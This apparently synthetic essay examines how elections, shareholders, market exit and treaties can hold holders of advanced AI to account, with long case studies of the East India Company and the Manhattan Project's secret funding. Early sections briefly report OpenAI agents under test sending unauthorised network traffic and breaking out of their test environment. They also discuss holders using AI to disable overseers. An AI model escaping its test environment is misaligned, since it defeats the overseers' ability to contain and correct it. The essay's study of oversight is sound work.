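# Elections, shareholder control, market exit and treaty oversight as accountability for holders of advanced AI

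## What accountability means and who holds advanced AI

Accountability is an arrangement in which some people have the right to judge how others use power, by standards that both sides accept, and to penalise them if they fall short. Voters have this right over a government, shareholders over a company's directors, and member states over the officials of an international organisation. Artificial intelligence has made accountability more important, because a small number of companies and governments now decide how to train and use the most capable systems, and their decisions affect a great many people who never chose those companies or governments. An institution with the power to make these decisions is a *holder* of advanced AI, and a person or body with the right to judge and penalise it is an *overseer*.

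Overseers can hold those who control advanced AI to account in four main ways. Elections and legislatures bind governments directly and companies through the law. Shareholder control lets a company's owners vote its directors in and out. Market exit is the power of customers, staff and investors to leave a company. Treaty oversight lets states that have signed an agreement inspect one another or vote on what a common body does, depending on its terms. None of these methods is new. In the eighteenth century, for example, shareholders and Parliament both tried to control the English East India Company.

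### Standards, information and sanctions

This report takes its working definition of accountability from *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005). Accountability in this sense requires standards of conduct, information about whether the power-wielder met them, and sanctions for failure. Unlike the everyday meaning, this definition also requires both parties to accept the standards as legitimate and recognise the overseer's right to apply them.

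An AI company that publishes a safety policy has supplied a standard. If nobody outside the company can check whether staff followed the policy, information is missing. If outsiders can check but can do nothing about what they find, there is no sanction, a situation that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls answerability. The company may name the person who made a decision and keep a full record of the reasons, but it still only owes an explanation. Accountability starts when the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

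Grant and Keohane thought information would be the easiest part of accountability to obtain, since websites had made publication cheap and critics would publish whatever an organisation kept back. That was a fair reading of the World Bank in 2005, but it fits the inside of an AI company much less well. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but, despite having full access, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

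Coercion is one of two ways of restraining power that look like accountability but work differently. In the 2004 draft of their article, Grant and Keohane use the example of Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president whose forces carried out ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. NATO's war against Serbia in 1999 punished him by force, and they do not count it as accountability, whatever politicians called it at the time. The election that he lost and tried to steal does count, and so does his appearance before the tribunal in The Hague, but the American pressure that got him there was coercion. The test is whether the penalty came from someone with a recognised right to impose it under a recognised standard.

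The other is the prior check, a rule that stops an act until someone else consents. A president's veto over legislation is a prior check, whereas impeachment is accountability, because it judges what an official has already done. In AI, a rule that no company may start a training run above a given size until an independent supervisor agrees would be a prior check, while an inquiry into a run that went wrong would be accountability. Grant and Keohane concede that the line blurs in practice, since fear of a later penalty can deter an abuse. That deterrence matters a good deal when the abuse can't be reversed.

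Bargaining also restrains power. A government that needs its neighbours' trade will adjust its policies to keep it, even if it has broken no standard and answers to no judge. Grant and Keohane call this a negotiation constraint and don't count it as an accountability mechanism, though they think it restrains strong states more than accountability does. Bargaining restrains a holder more the greater its *dependence*, meaning how much it would lose if its voters, workers, customers, investors or allies withdrew.

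### Who has the right to judge

Grant and Keohane describe two rival models of who has the right to judge those who wield power. In the delegation model, that right belongs to those who entrusted the power. In the participation model, it belongs to those whom the power affects. Each model has a strict and a loose version. Under strict delegation, an agent must do what the principal wants, as an employee would. Under loose delegation, a trustee may use discretion and answers only for performing the duties of the office faithfully. Judges are trustees, and their duty includes refusing whoever appointed them when the law requires it. Under strict participation, direct democracy makes officials the instruments of the people. Under loose participation, a populist leader acts freely and then asks the people to approve the results.

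The World Bank shows why the choice matters. It answers to the governments that fund it, and senior officials who badly antagonise the United States lose their posts, which is how delegation should work. Its critics want it to answer to the poor people affected by its projects. Calling the Bank "unaccountable" hides this disagreement. *Accountability in World Politics* (Keohane, 2006) restates the dispute as one over "accountability to whom?"

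Democratic elections satisfy both models because citizens both grant the government its power and live under it. People in other countries may also be affected by the government's decisions, but they have no vote. The participation model cannot simply be extended to everyone a decision affects. Grant and Keohane observe that anyone who buys petrol could then claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

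The difficulty is acute for AI companies. Investors supply their money and give directors their authority, but the people affected may be nearly everybody, and no institution brings those people together as a public with a vote. Shareholders are a poor substitute. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. Their argument leaves room for an exception, since shareholders may well object when the harm also costs the firm money.

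### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. Four of them (hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal) rest mainly on delegation, and the other three (market, peer and public reputational) rest on participation. The table below pairs each mechanism with an overseer that has some leverage over an AI holder in 2026.

Several examples concern Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and had to describe its overseers publicly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees, that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO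 prospectus*, five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In September, the company promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees. That month, a scientific panel on AI created by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment.

| Mechanism | Who judges, and the penalty | An overseer in 2026 | Channel |
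|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation; lost pay, duties or post | Anthropic's board, over its chief executive | Shareholder control |
| Supervisory | One organisation acting as principal over another; limits on its freedom to act, loss of office | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, over Anthropic's board | Shareholder control; treaty oversight |
| Fiscal | Funders; a smaller budget | The United States Congress, over the Pentagon's AI programmes | Elections and legislatures |
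| Legal | Courts; anything from narrower authority to criminal punishment | Delaware's courts, over Anthropic's directors | Supports all four |
| Market | Investors and consumers; lost sales, dearer capital | Anthropic's five largest customers | Market exit |
| Peer | Counterpart organisations; lost cooperation | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Treaty oversight, where states inspect each other |
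| Public reputational | Peers and the general public; lost prestige | The UN's scientific panel, over OpenAI | Feeds all four |

The table has no row for elections. Grant and Keohane deliberately left them out because no global institution faces an electorate, so elections enter the table only through a legislature's power over money. The omission matters a great deal for a government that holds advanced AI, because elections are the only way ordinary people can remove its leaders.

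Shareholders also fit the article's categories awkwardly. It lists them under the market, where they can sell or demand a higher return. But a shareholder who votes against a director is acting more like a principal controlling an agent. Treaty oversight is spread over two rows for a similar reason. States that sit on the board of a body they created are supervising it, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were judging each other as peers when they admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites under their 1987 agreement.

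The penalties in the table vary widely in force. A trust that can dismiss directors can impose a real penalty. The evaluators at Anthropic can inspect and warn, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nothing announced so far would let them stop anything.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, is about the difference between the shareholder who sells and the shareholder who votes. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, political party or state they rely on deteriorates. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change from within, which he called voice. When customers leave, revenue falls, and managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Voice takes more effort, but managers learn from it what to fix.

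Hirschman used the Nigerian railways to challenge economists' tendency to assume that easy exit keeps institutions accountable. The railways kept performing badly even as they lost freight to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service had moved to the roads, so the railways lost the customers most likely to use what Hirschman called voice, or pressure to improve from within. The managers trusted the treasury to cover their losses, so losing customers worried them less than angry customers with no alternative would have.

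That argument combines two claims, and either can hold without the other. Exit weakens voice when the most demanding members leave first, and it fails to punish an institution that can do without those who leave. A company whose loudest critic is also an indispensable customer may still be forced to change when that customer leaves. But Hirschman also held that the possibility of leaving can strengthen voice, since managers listen more closely to complaints from people who might go.

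Loyalty, his third term, is an attachment that keeps people in a failing institution longer than their interests alone would. It delays exit, which gives voice time to work and keeps the attentive members inside, where they can press for change. But an institution can go on disappointing members who will not leave.

In a later essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had underrated voice. He had treated exit as generally free unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money, so the comparison favored exit. He changed his view partly because taking part in a protest or a campaign can itself benefit the participants.

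Anthropic employees tried both leaving and objecting from inside in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, stayed. He said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above ten per cent and that his employer had no plan yet for making far more capable systems safe. The company lost a researcher when Coxon left, while Hubinger can go on objecting with inside knowledge that a former employee gradually loses. Some overseers cannot leave. An index fund buys every share in a market index, so it cannot sell the one company it dislikes and has to rely on its vote.

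### The holders at the end of 2026

Most of the institutions that decide how to train and use the most capable AI systems are American companies, and their legal forms vary. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Anthropic is a Delaware company with the same public benefit form, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a share structure that *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens to those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta are listed companies with dual-class shares, some of which carry far more votes than others, so the founders keep control with a small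 stake. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. Microsoft, which trains its own models, has no controlling shareholder. Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, operate under the regulators of a one-party state. The United States government holds advanced AI chiefly by buying it, above all for its armed forces, and answers to voters and to Congress. No international body trains or runs any of the most capable systems.

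Grant and Keohane judged multilateral organisations to be the most constrained power-wielders in world politics, because governments supervise them closely and fund them. They judged firms to be weakly constrained unless they had a consumer brand to protect, and great powers to be hardly constrained from outside. Firms and great powers hold almost all advanced AI, so by this assessment the prospects for accountability are poor. Some of those firms do have famous consumer products, which gives their customers more leverage than customers of a little-known parts supplier would have.

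Different groups also hold the powers that an overseer would want to combine. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that companies build the systems and decide what to do with them, independent evaluators may examine and warn, investors can price risk but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

### Decisive capability and acts that nobody can undo

*Decisive AI capability* means AI strong enough to let its holder prevail over its rivals and overseers even if they combine. There is no sign that any institution has it today. This is a much higher bar than having the best model, because a coalition could still stop the holder of the best model. In the classical European balance of power, individually weaker states could join forces against one that was becoming overwhelming.

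A country can be nearly immune to outside pressure while still far short of decisive capability. France, Germany and Russia tried in 2003 to restrain the United States over Iraq by denying the invasion legitimacy, and Grant and Keohane concluded that the United States was largely beyond the reach of such sanctions. Keohane later wrote that extremely powerful states seem virtually immune if they refuse to be held to account. But American voters could still remove the president, and Congress could refuse him money. Decisive capability would put its holder beyond domestic overseers as well, because they would have too little power of their own to hold it to account.

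Penalties that come after an act cannot undo irreversible damage, and some acts prevent punishment altogether. If a company's negligence with an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, courts could still punish the company but could not undo the deaths. If a holder used AI to disable its legislature, courts and rivals, nobody would be left with the power to punish it.

A little arithmetic shows why the threat of punishment weakens so badly against an act of this kind. Let the holder gain G if the act succeeds and suffer a penalty L if it fails, and let s be the probability of success. Since only a failed attempt leads to punishment, the threat deters a calculating holder only if

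(1 − s) × L > s × G

To deter an attempt with even odds of success, the penalty for failure has to be larger than the gain. At a 90% chance of success it has to be more than nine times as large, and the required penalty grows without limit as success approaches certainty. With an ordinary abuse, by contrast, the overseers survive and can punish success as well as failure. The model is crude because it ignores conscience and treats the holder as one person, when staff might refuse to carry out the plan.

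Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under real control only if somebody can prevent it before the point of no return. They therefore want an outside supervisor with authority to halt a short published list of actions, such as starting very large training runs. This prior check has weaknesses too. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a rule for triggering a stop moves discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger. A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide authority over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

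Judgement after the fact has some value even against a holder seeking decisive power, because the holder could hardly seize it in one unannounced move. It would first have to raise money, buy computing equipment, train a succession of models and persuade people to work on them, and overseers could judge each of those steps while they still had the means to punish. For accountability to be enough, the overseers have to notice and act on the early steps before the holder takes the last one.

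### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare forms of accountability that seem as different as a vote in Parliament, a sale of shares, a consumer boycott and a weapons inspection. Anthropic's five largest customers, a small and fairly transparent example of market exit, show how the questions can be answered.

1. Who can invoke the channel? Some channels need a majority, some need unanimity, and some need only one determined person. Any of the five customers can leave without asking the other four.

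2. What can they see? The customers see how well the models work, what they cost, and whatever the company publishes. They have no view of a training run in progress.

3. What can they impose? Together the five account for about a quarter of revenue, but Financial Express also quotes the company as saying that no single customer passed 10%. One departure would hurt, and all five leaving at once would be a serious blow.

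4. How long does it take? Anthropic charges mainly by use, so its income starts to fall as soon as a customer sends its work elsewhere. Rebuilding software around another company's model can take the customer longer.

5. Does the holder still need them? This is Hirschman's railway problem. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about eight times its revenue for the first half of 2026, and could survive the loss of its largest customers for some time. It has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing, which it cannot pay for unless customers or investors keep supplying the money.

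## The East India Company: shareholders against Parliament

The East India Company was a private trading business that came to govern much of India. Its royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, along with the right to found settlements and wage war. In 1757 Robert Clive led the Company's troops to victory over the Nawab of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Estimates of the income ranged from £2 million to £4 million a year, according to Huw Bowen's *The Business of Empire*.

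In Britain, shareholders could hold the Company to account by electing its directors, and Parliament could do so by deciding whether to renew its monopoly. Both tried, sometimes against each other, in the century between the Battle of Plassey and the end of Company rule in 1858. The Indians who paid the Company's taxes had no vote in either body.

### Votes, dividends and jobs

The shareholders, or proprietors, met as the Court of Proprietors, also called the General Court. Every year they elected twenty-four directors, each of whom had to own at least £2,000 of stock. This Court of Directors ran the trade and sent orders to India from an office in Leadenhall Street, London. The proprietors could overrule it, and Bowen (1991), in *The 'Little Parliament'*, calls their assembly the ultimate sovereign body within the Company.

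Before 1773 a proprietor needed £500 of stock to vote, and extra stock brought no extra votes. Large holders got round this by splitting their stock among friends, who voted as they wished and returned it after the election. A man with £10,000 could control twenty votes this way. Until 1767 a friend could vote after owning the stock for an hour. Parliament then required six months' ownership, and in 1773 it raised the threshold to £1,000 held for a year. The Company also adopted the scale described in *Government of the East India Company*, under which £3,000 brought two votes, £6,000 three and more than £10,000 four, the maximum. £10,000 split among ten friends still brought ten votes, but the owner now had to trust them with his stock for a year.

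The Company had 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773. In a study of the period from about 1750 to 1820, Bowen put the share of the stock in foreign or overseas hands at almost 40 per cent. Bowen (2009), in *People*, describes how speculation and infighting in the 1760s changed the mix of proprietors very quickly.

After 1765 the proprietors wanted a share of Bengal's taxes. Against the directors' opposition, they raised the dividend from 6 per cent, its level in the early 1760s, to 10 per cent in 1766 and 12½ per cent in 1767. On a nominal capital of £3.2 million, that increased the annual cost from £192,000 to £400,000. Clive also stood to gain. He had written home in cipher four months before the emperor's grant, and his attorneys' records show that they borrowed £54,600 to speculate in the stock (Bowen, 1987, *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766*).

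The proprietors had set the dividend when income was at its peak. Bowen, citing a parliamentary report, puts the Company's net territorial revenue in Bengal at £2.55 million in 1766–7 and £2.01 million in 1770–1. Its spending there had meanwhile reached £3.2 million a year. News from Bengal was also slow to reach London. Word of the diwani took more than six months, and one of Clive's letters took eleven.

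Jobs mattered as much as dividends. Directors earned only £150 a year, but they could appoint young men to posts in India. Official salaries there were tiny, and the holders made their money by trading privately and taking presents from Indian rulers. A Commons committee later listed nearly £6 million of presents between 1757 and 1766, excluding Clive's reward after Plassey. The struggle over appointments weakened discipline, because an official in Bengal who disobeyed orders could hope that his friends would win the next directors' election.

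### The famine of 1769–70

Estimates of the deaths in the Bengal famine differ widely. Courtenay Ilbert writes in his legal history *Government of India* that more than a third of the inhabitants died. The historian William Dalrymple puts the toll at perhaps a fifth in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (DT Next, 2026). Gautam Mukunda, who writes about management for Bloomberg, gives a range of one million to ten million in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star, 2026), and adds that the Company raised taxes during the famine.

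The dividend stayed at 12 or 12½ per cent. In August and September 1769, before they knew of the famine, the shareholders had debated sending supervisors to Bengal. Three supervisors sailed, but their ship disappeared after leaving the Cape. In 1771 the directors ordered the Company's own staff to take over tax collection from Indian officials, a measure meant more to secure revenue than to help the famine's survivors. When the directors proposed sending another commission in 1772, Parliament forbade it because the Company could not afford the expense.

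Proprietors did punish directors in these years, but for speculating in the Company's stock. George Johnstone and William Crichton, two well-informed stockholders, kept asking questions in the General Court until they exposed the group of directors responsible. The scandal ruined several careers, including that of the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke. The episode fits Grant and Keohane's low expectations of stockholders.

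### Parliament's bargains, 1767 to 1773

British governments regularly sold the Company its privileges. In 1730 the Company paid for an extension of its monopoly with an interest-free advance of £200,000. In 1744 it obtained another extension, to 1780, in return for a loan of more than £1 million at 3 per cent. Bogart (2015), in *'There can be no Partnership with the King'*, argues that repeated renegotiation and the state's demands for money held back the Company's performance.

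Bengal gave shareholders and Parliament more to contest. In November 1766, two months after the proprietors had voted for a 10 per cent dividend, the House of Commons set up an inquiry into the Company, which led to five Acts in 1767. Parliament overruled the General Court's vote for a 12½ per cent dividend and capped the dividend at 10 per cent. Under a bargain that Ilbert describes as forced, the Company also agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year for two years in return for keeping its territory and revenues. The annual payment was as much as the 12½ per cent dividend would have cost. The pamphlet *A Caution to the Directors of the East-India Company* warned them that a half-yearly dividend they had already declared would break the law.

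A new agreement in 1769 extended the Company's payment to the state for five years and let the dividend rise in steps back to 12½ per cent. If the dividend fell below 10 per cent, the payment would fall too. This gave ministers, like the proprietors, an interest in high dividends as famine began in Bengal.

The Company could not afford both. It owed more than £6 million, it paid for an army of about 30,000 men, and Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated it in the south in 1769. In June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a banker who had speculated heavily in Company stock, fled his office, leaving debts of £550,000, and his bank's failure set off a credit crisis across Britain and Europe. In July the directors admitted that the Company was £1,293,000 short of the next three months' payments. In August the chairman told Lord North, the prime minister, that only a public loan of £1 million could save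 the Company.

Lord North used the Company's request for a loan to rewrite its constitution. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million at 4 per cent, suspended its annual payment to the government and limited its dividend to 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. The Company also had to show the Treasury its accounts every six months. In the preamble to the Regulating Act, Parliament declared that the Company's charters lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses", which it said had harmed public credit and commerce.

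The Act required the directors to send ministers copies of letters from India about revenue, war and government within fourteen days of receiving them. Parliament appointed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors for five years, and only the king could remove them, at the directors' request. The Act barred senior officials from taking presents or trading for themselves, and offenders had to forfeit double what they had received. It also lengthened directors' terms from one year to four, which gave the proprietors fewer chances to replace them.

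Parts of this scheme failed at once. Three of the four councillors usually voted against Hastings, so he could not govern until one of the three died in 1776. A new royal court in Calcutta gave Indians a rare chance to sue, and in the Patna case an Indian plaintiff won heavy damages from Company officials. Parliament reversed this gain in 1781 by barring the court from revenue matters and from suits against the Company's local judges. It also had the officials released from prison while they appealed.

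### Fox, Pitt and the Hastings trial

In 1782 the Commons called for the recall of Hastings and the directors agreed, but the proprietors overruled them in the General Court and he stayed in office.

Charles James Fox, a leader of the government that took office in 1783, proposed a bill to transfer all the Company's powers to seven commissioners. The bill named the commissioners, and the king could dismiss them only if a House of Parliament asked him to. Opponents said that Fox's friends would control every appointment in India. The Commons passed the bill, but George III let it be known that he would treat any peer who supported it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it in December 1783, and the king dismissed the government.

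William Pitt the Younger, the next prime minister, gained more control over the Company with a less ambitious bill. His India Act of 1784 left trade and appointments to the directors but gave control over political decisions to a Board of Control, a committee of ministers and privy councillors. The Board could read the directors' correspondence on war, government and revenue and change their orders. The Crown could recall a governor-general without the Company's consent. Proprietors lost the right to overturn a decision that the Board had approved, so they could not repeat what they had done in 1782.

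Hastings came home in 1785, and the Commons impeached him for his conduct in India. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, led the prosecution before the House of Lords. The trial opened in February 1788 and ended in acquittal in April 1795, after which the Company gave Hastings a pension. Dalrymple thinks that Burke chose the wrong man. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020) of his history of the Company, *The Anarchy*, he finds Hastings largely innocent and blames the Company for much that happened in spite of him. Edward Thurlow, who presided at the opening, said that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Seven years on trial were a severe penalty for Hastings, but the proceedings could not punish the Company.

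### The charter runs out

After 1784, Parliament gained the most control over the Company when its monopoly came up for renewal. The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the monopoly for twenty years, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. In 1833 it ended that monopoly too and told the Company to stop trading. The shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10½ per cent, paid out of Indian taxes, and so had little reason to care how the Company governed. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's government of India and its army to the Crown.

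| Step | Lever | Result | Years since Plassey | Years since the famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of 1767 | Parliament's claim to the conquered territory | Annual payment; dividend cap | 10 | Before it |
| Loan and Regulating Act, 1773 | The Company's need for cash | Reports to ministers; appointed governor-general | 16 | 3 |
| Fox's bill, 1783 | A majority in the Commons | Defeat in the Lords | 26 | 13 |
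| India Act, 1784 | Legislation; renewed money troubles | Board of Control | 27 | 14 |
| Hastings trial, to 1795 | Impeachment | Acquittal | 38 | 25 |
| Charter Act, 1813 | Expiry of the monopoly | Open trade with India | 56 | 43 |
| Charter Act, 1833 | Expiry of the monopoly | End of trading | 76 | 63 |
| Transfer to the Crown, 1858 | Legislation after the rebellion | End of Company rule | 101 | 88 |

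### Why Parliament prevailed

Parliament may have intervened because the Company needed a loan and a charter, or because ministers wanted its revenue. The events of 1767 support the revenue explanation. The Company was not asking for a rescue, its monopoly had thirteen years to run, and the main result was £400,000 a year for the Treasury. But revenue alone does not explain the events of 1773, when ministers gave up the annual payment and lent the Company £1.4 million while taking far more power over it than before.

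The Company's need for money explains the later steps toward parliamentary control better than its revenue does. The Company accepted Lord North's terms when it could not pay its bills, and it gave up its trading privileges as they expired. Its revenue drew ministers' attention, but they were able to control it because it needed money. Opinion also changed, which neither revenue nor need explains. Bowen writes that a campaign against corruption at home led to tighter control of imperial institutions from the 1780s, while Adam Smith's economic ideas made monopolies unpopular.

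The state also needed the Company, whose stock was important to public credit. This may be why Parliament rescued and supervised it for so long before abolishing its rule. As part of the rescue, Parliament passed the Tea Act of 1773 to help the Company sell its surplus tea. The Act provoked the Boston Tea Party, and Dalrymple says it lost Britain the thirteen colonies, though the quarrel over taxing them was already years old.

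The proprietors had much less leverage because the Company, once it could buy Indian goods with Bengal's taxes, had little use for new share capital. Their power rested on voting rights that Parliament could rewrite and did rewrite.

The Company had financial ties to many members of Parliament, but these did not stop Parliament from imposing conditions on it. A parliamentary inquiry in 1693 found that the Company had bribed politicians with its shares. Men who had grown rich in India later bought seats for themselves and influence over other members, according to the Lowy Institute's *Book review* of *The Anarchy*. Dalrymple says around 40 per cent of the Commons owned Company stock, while Mukunda says nearly a quarter owned stock or drew Company pay in the 1770s. Neither gives a source, and Mukunda's figure is lower even though it also counts members on Company pay. Even the lower figure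 would be a large bloc, yet both Acts of 1773 passed by enormous majorities. Members who held stock in a nearly bankrupt company had good reason to accept a rescue with conditions.

The Company's army did not help it resist Parliament. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British Army, but they were in India. The directors, shareholders and sale rooms were in London, within reach of British law. The Company also relied on British forces, including the Royal Navy, which helped it recover Calcutta in 1757.

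### How far the reforms curbed abuse

Historians disagree partly because they are considering different abuses. Bowen sees a clear path of intervention from 1773 onwards, which turned the Company from an independent business into an arm of the state. Officials lost the right to take presents and received high salaries instead. The governor-general received £25,000 a year under the Regulating Act, whereas the governor of Madras had earned £300 in salary and allowances in 1698. Lord Cornwallis, who governed from 1786 to 1793, separated tax collection from trade.

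Ilbert, a lawyer, was more critical of the drafting and thought the Regulating Act so vague that conflict between the governor's council and the court was inevitable. Dalrymple goes further, saying that Parliament regained control only in 1858, after the damage in India was done, and that exploitation continued much as before under the Crown. By the 1860s opium supplied about a sixth of British India's revenue.

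The record of conquest supports Dalrymple. Parliament declared in the Act of 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's honour, and Bowen says those in London always opposed new annexations, but governors-general kept fighting and annexing territory. By 1833 the Company ruled 500,000 square miles and 93.7 million people, most of them acquired after Parliament created the Board of Control. Parliament was fairly good at stopping officials from enriching themselves, but it did much less for the Indians who paid the taxes or lived through the wars.

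### Comparisons with AI companies

Dalrymple and Mukunda both compare the Company with today's technology firms. Mukunda notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with national leaders at the 2026 G7 summit, and that AI companies spend money on elections much as the Company bought influence. Dalrymple points to private control over war. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to enable his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly thwarting a Ukrainian drone operation.

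Some of these comparisons are weak. Dalrymple compares Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, but market value reflects expected profits over many years. He also describes the Company as "answerable to nobody but its shareholders". That was roughly true in 1765 but wrong by 1803, when the Company's army had reached 200,000 men and ministers had been able to rewrite its orders for nearly twenty years. Supervision did not stop the conquests, which suggests that a regulator may not be enough.

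Anwar Halari, of the Open University, points out that modern corporations have no comparable military strength and that their governance has improved. But the improvement is uneven, because founders with dual-class shares can keep control without splitting their stock among friends.

Parliament also had different means of control over the Company than Congress has over American AI companies. The Company's monopoly expired on a known date, so Parliament could set conditions each time it came up for renewal. An American AI company does not need permission from Congress every twenty years to continue operating, and none has yet had to ask for a public loan, as the Company did.

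Governments can at least act faster than Lord North could, because AI companies operate mostly in their home countries and officials can reach them in days. Dalrymple cites China's decision in 2020 to stop the stock market flotation of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. He also cites the Pentagon's move against Anthropic in 2026, though in that case the government was trying to remove the company's limits on military use of its models.

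Distance protected the Company, but it also protected Britain, because an army in Bengal was of little use against Parliament. An AI system that could disable communications or sway voters would work as well in its holder's own capital as abroad.

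## The Manhattan Project: elections and a secret programme

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, all of it public money. In 1944 only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew that they were paying for an atomic bomb. Parliament had gained power over the East India Company because the Company needed cash, and by that reasoning Congress should have had even more power over the Manhattan Project, which had no other income. Voters could see, at most, that the Army was building something very large in Tennessee and Washington State.

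### Hiding the money

The first federal outlay was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 28 December 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to produce uranium and plutonium for bombs. The report he received itemised $500 million of spending, about a quarter of the eventual cost to the government.

At first the War Department funded the project with money that Congress had voted for other things. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) told Henry Stimson, who ran the department, that the funds had come from the Army Corps of Engineers and from a budget line called "Expediting Production". Patterson was Stimson's deputy and supervised that budget line himself.

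By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead and wanted Congress to vote money specifically for the bomb. In February Stimson met the leaders of both parties in the House, with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who organised the government's wartime science. Stimson and Bush met a few senators in June. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter, reconstructs these meetings in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. An official telephoned one senator an hour beforehand and told him to keep his destination secret even from his staff. Another senator, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of fission until that day.

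The leaders agreed, and Congress voted $800 million under "Expediting Production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item. When one of the legislators who knew the secret told a reporter, Speaker Sam Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter never did.

The building sites were much harder to hide than the budget. Patterson wrote that the project employed 120,000 people, that the department had struggled to recruit them, and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from constituents. So officials told House subcommittees in closed sessions that part of the money was for a most secret project. In February 1945 they gave one subcommittee the total so far, $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

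Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who toured military sites looking for waste, was more stubborn. Patterson had talked him out of a visit in 1944. A year later Engel threatened to demand an investigation, and Patterson told him and two colleagues that he himself didn't know the nature of the project. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel finally visited the Tennessee site after Roosevelt's death. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, claimed that the visiting congressmen asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson advises caution about some of Groves's claims.

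Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, gave up sooner. He chaired a committee that the Senate had created unanimously in 1941 to investigate defence contracts. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building its plutonium works. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a history published by the Energy Department, recounts that Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, a promise he had no means of checking. Patterson also records that the committee decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused.

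### Two elections and the decisions around them

Americans voted in two national elections between the start of large-scale work and the destruction of Hiroshima.

| Date | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 1942 | Congressional elections | Voters |
| 28 December 1942 | Approval of full-scale plants | Roosevelt |
| February to June 1944 | Secret agreement to fund the bomb | Seven or eight legislators |
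| 7 November 1944 | Roosevelt's re-election, with Truman as vice-president | Voters |
| 31 May to 6 June 1945 | Advice on using the bomb | A committee advising Stimson and Truman |
| 6 August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and first public announcement | Truman |
| 1 August 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | Congress and Truman |
| 5 November 1946 | First national elections after the announcement | Voters |

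In 1942 the Democrats lost more than forty seats in the House, and eight weeks later Roosevelt committed the country to building the bomb. Neither event influenced the other. In 1944 Roosevelt's opponent, Thomas Dewey, could not campaign on the project because he did not know about it. Voters also chose a vice-president, Harry Truman, who did not know about it either. Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Stimson gave him a full briefing on 25 April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), prepared two days before the briefing, put the power of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Hiroshima was bombed less than fifteen weeks after the briefing.

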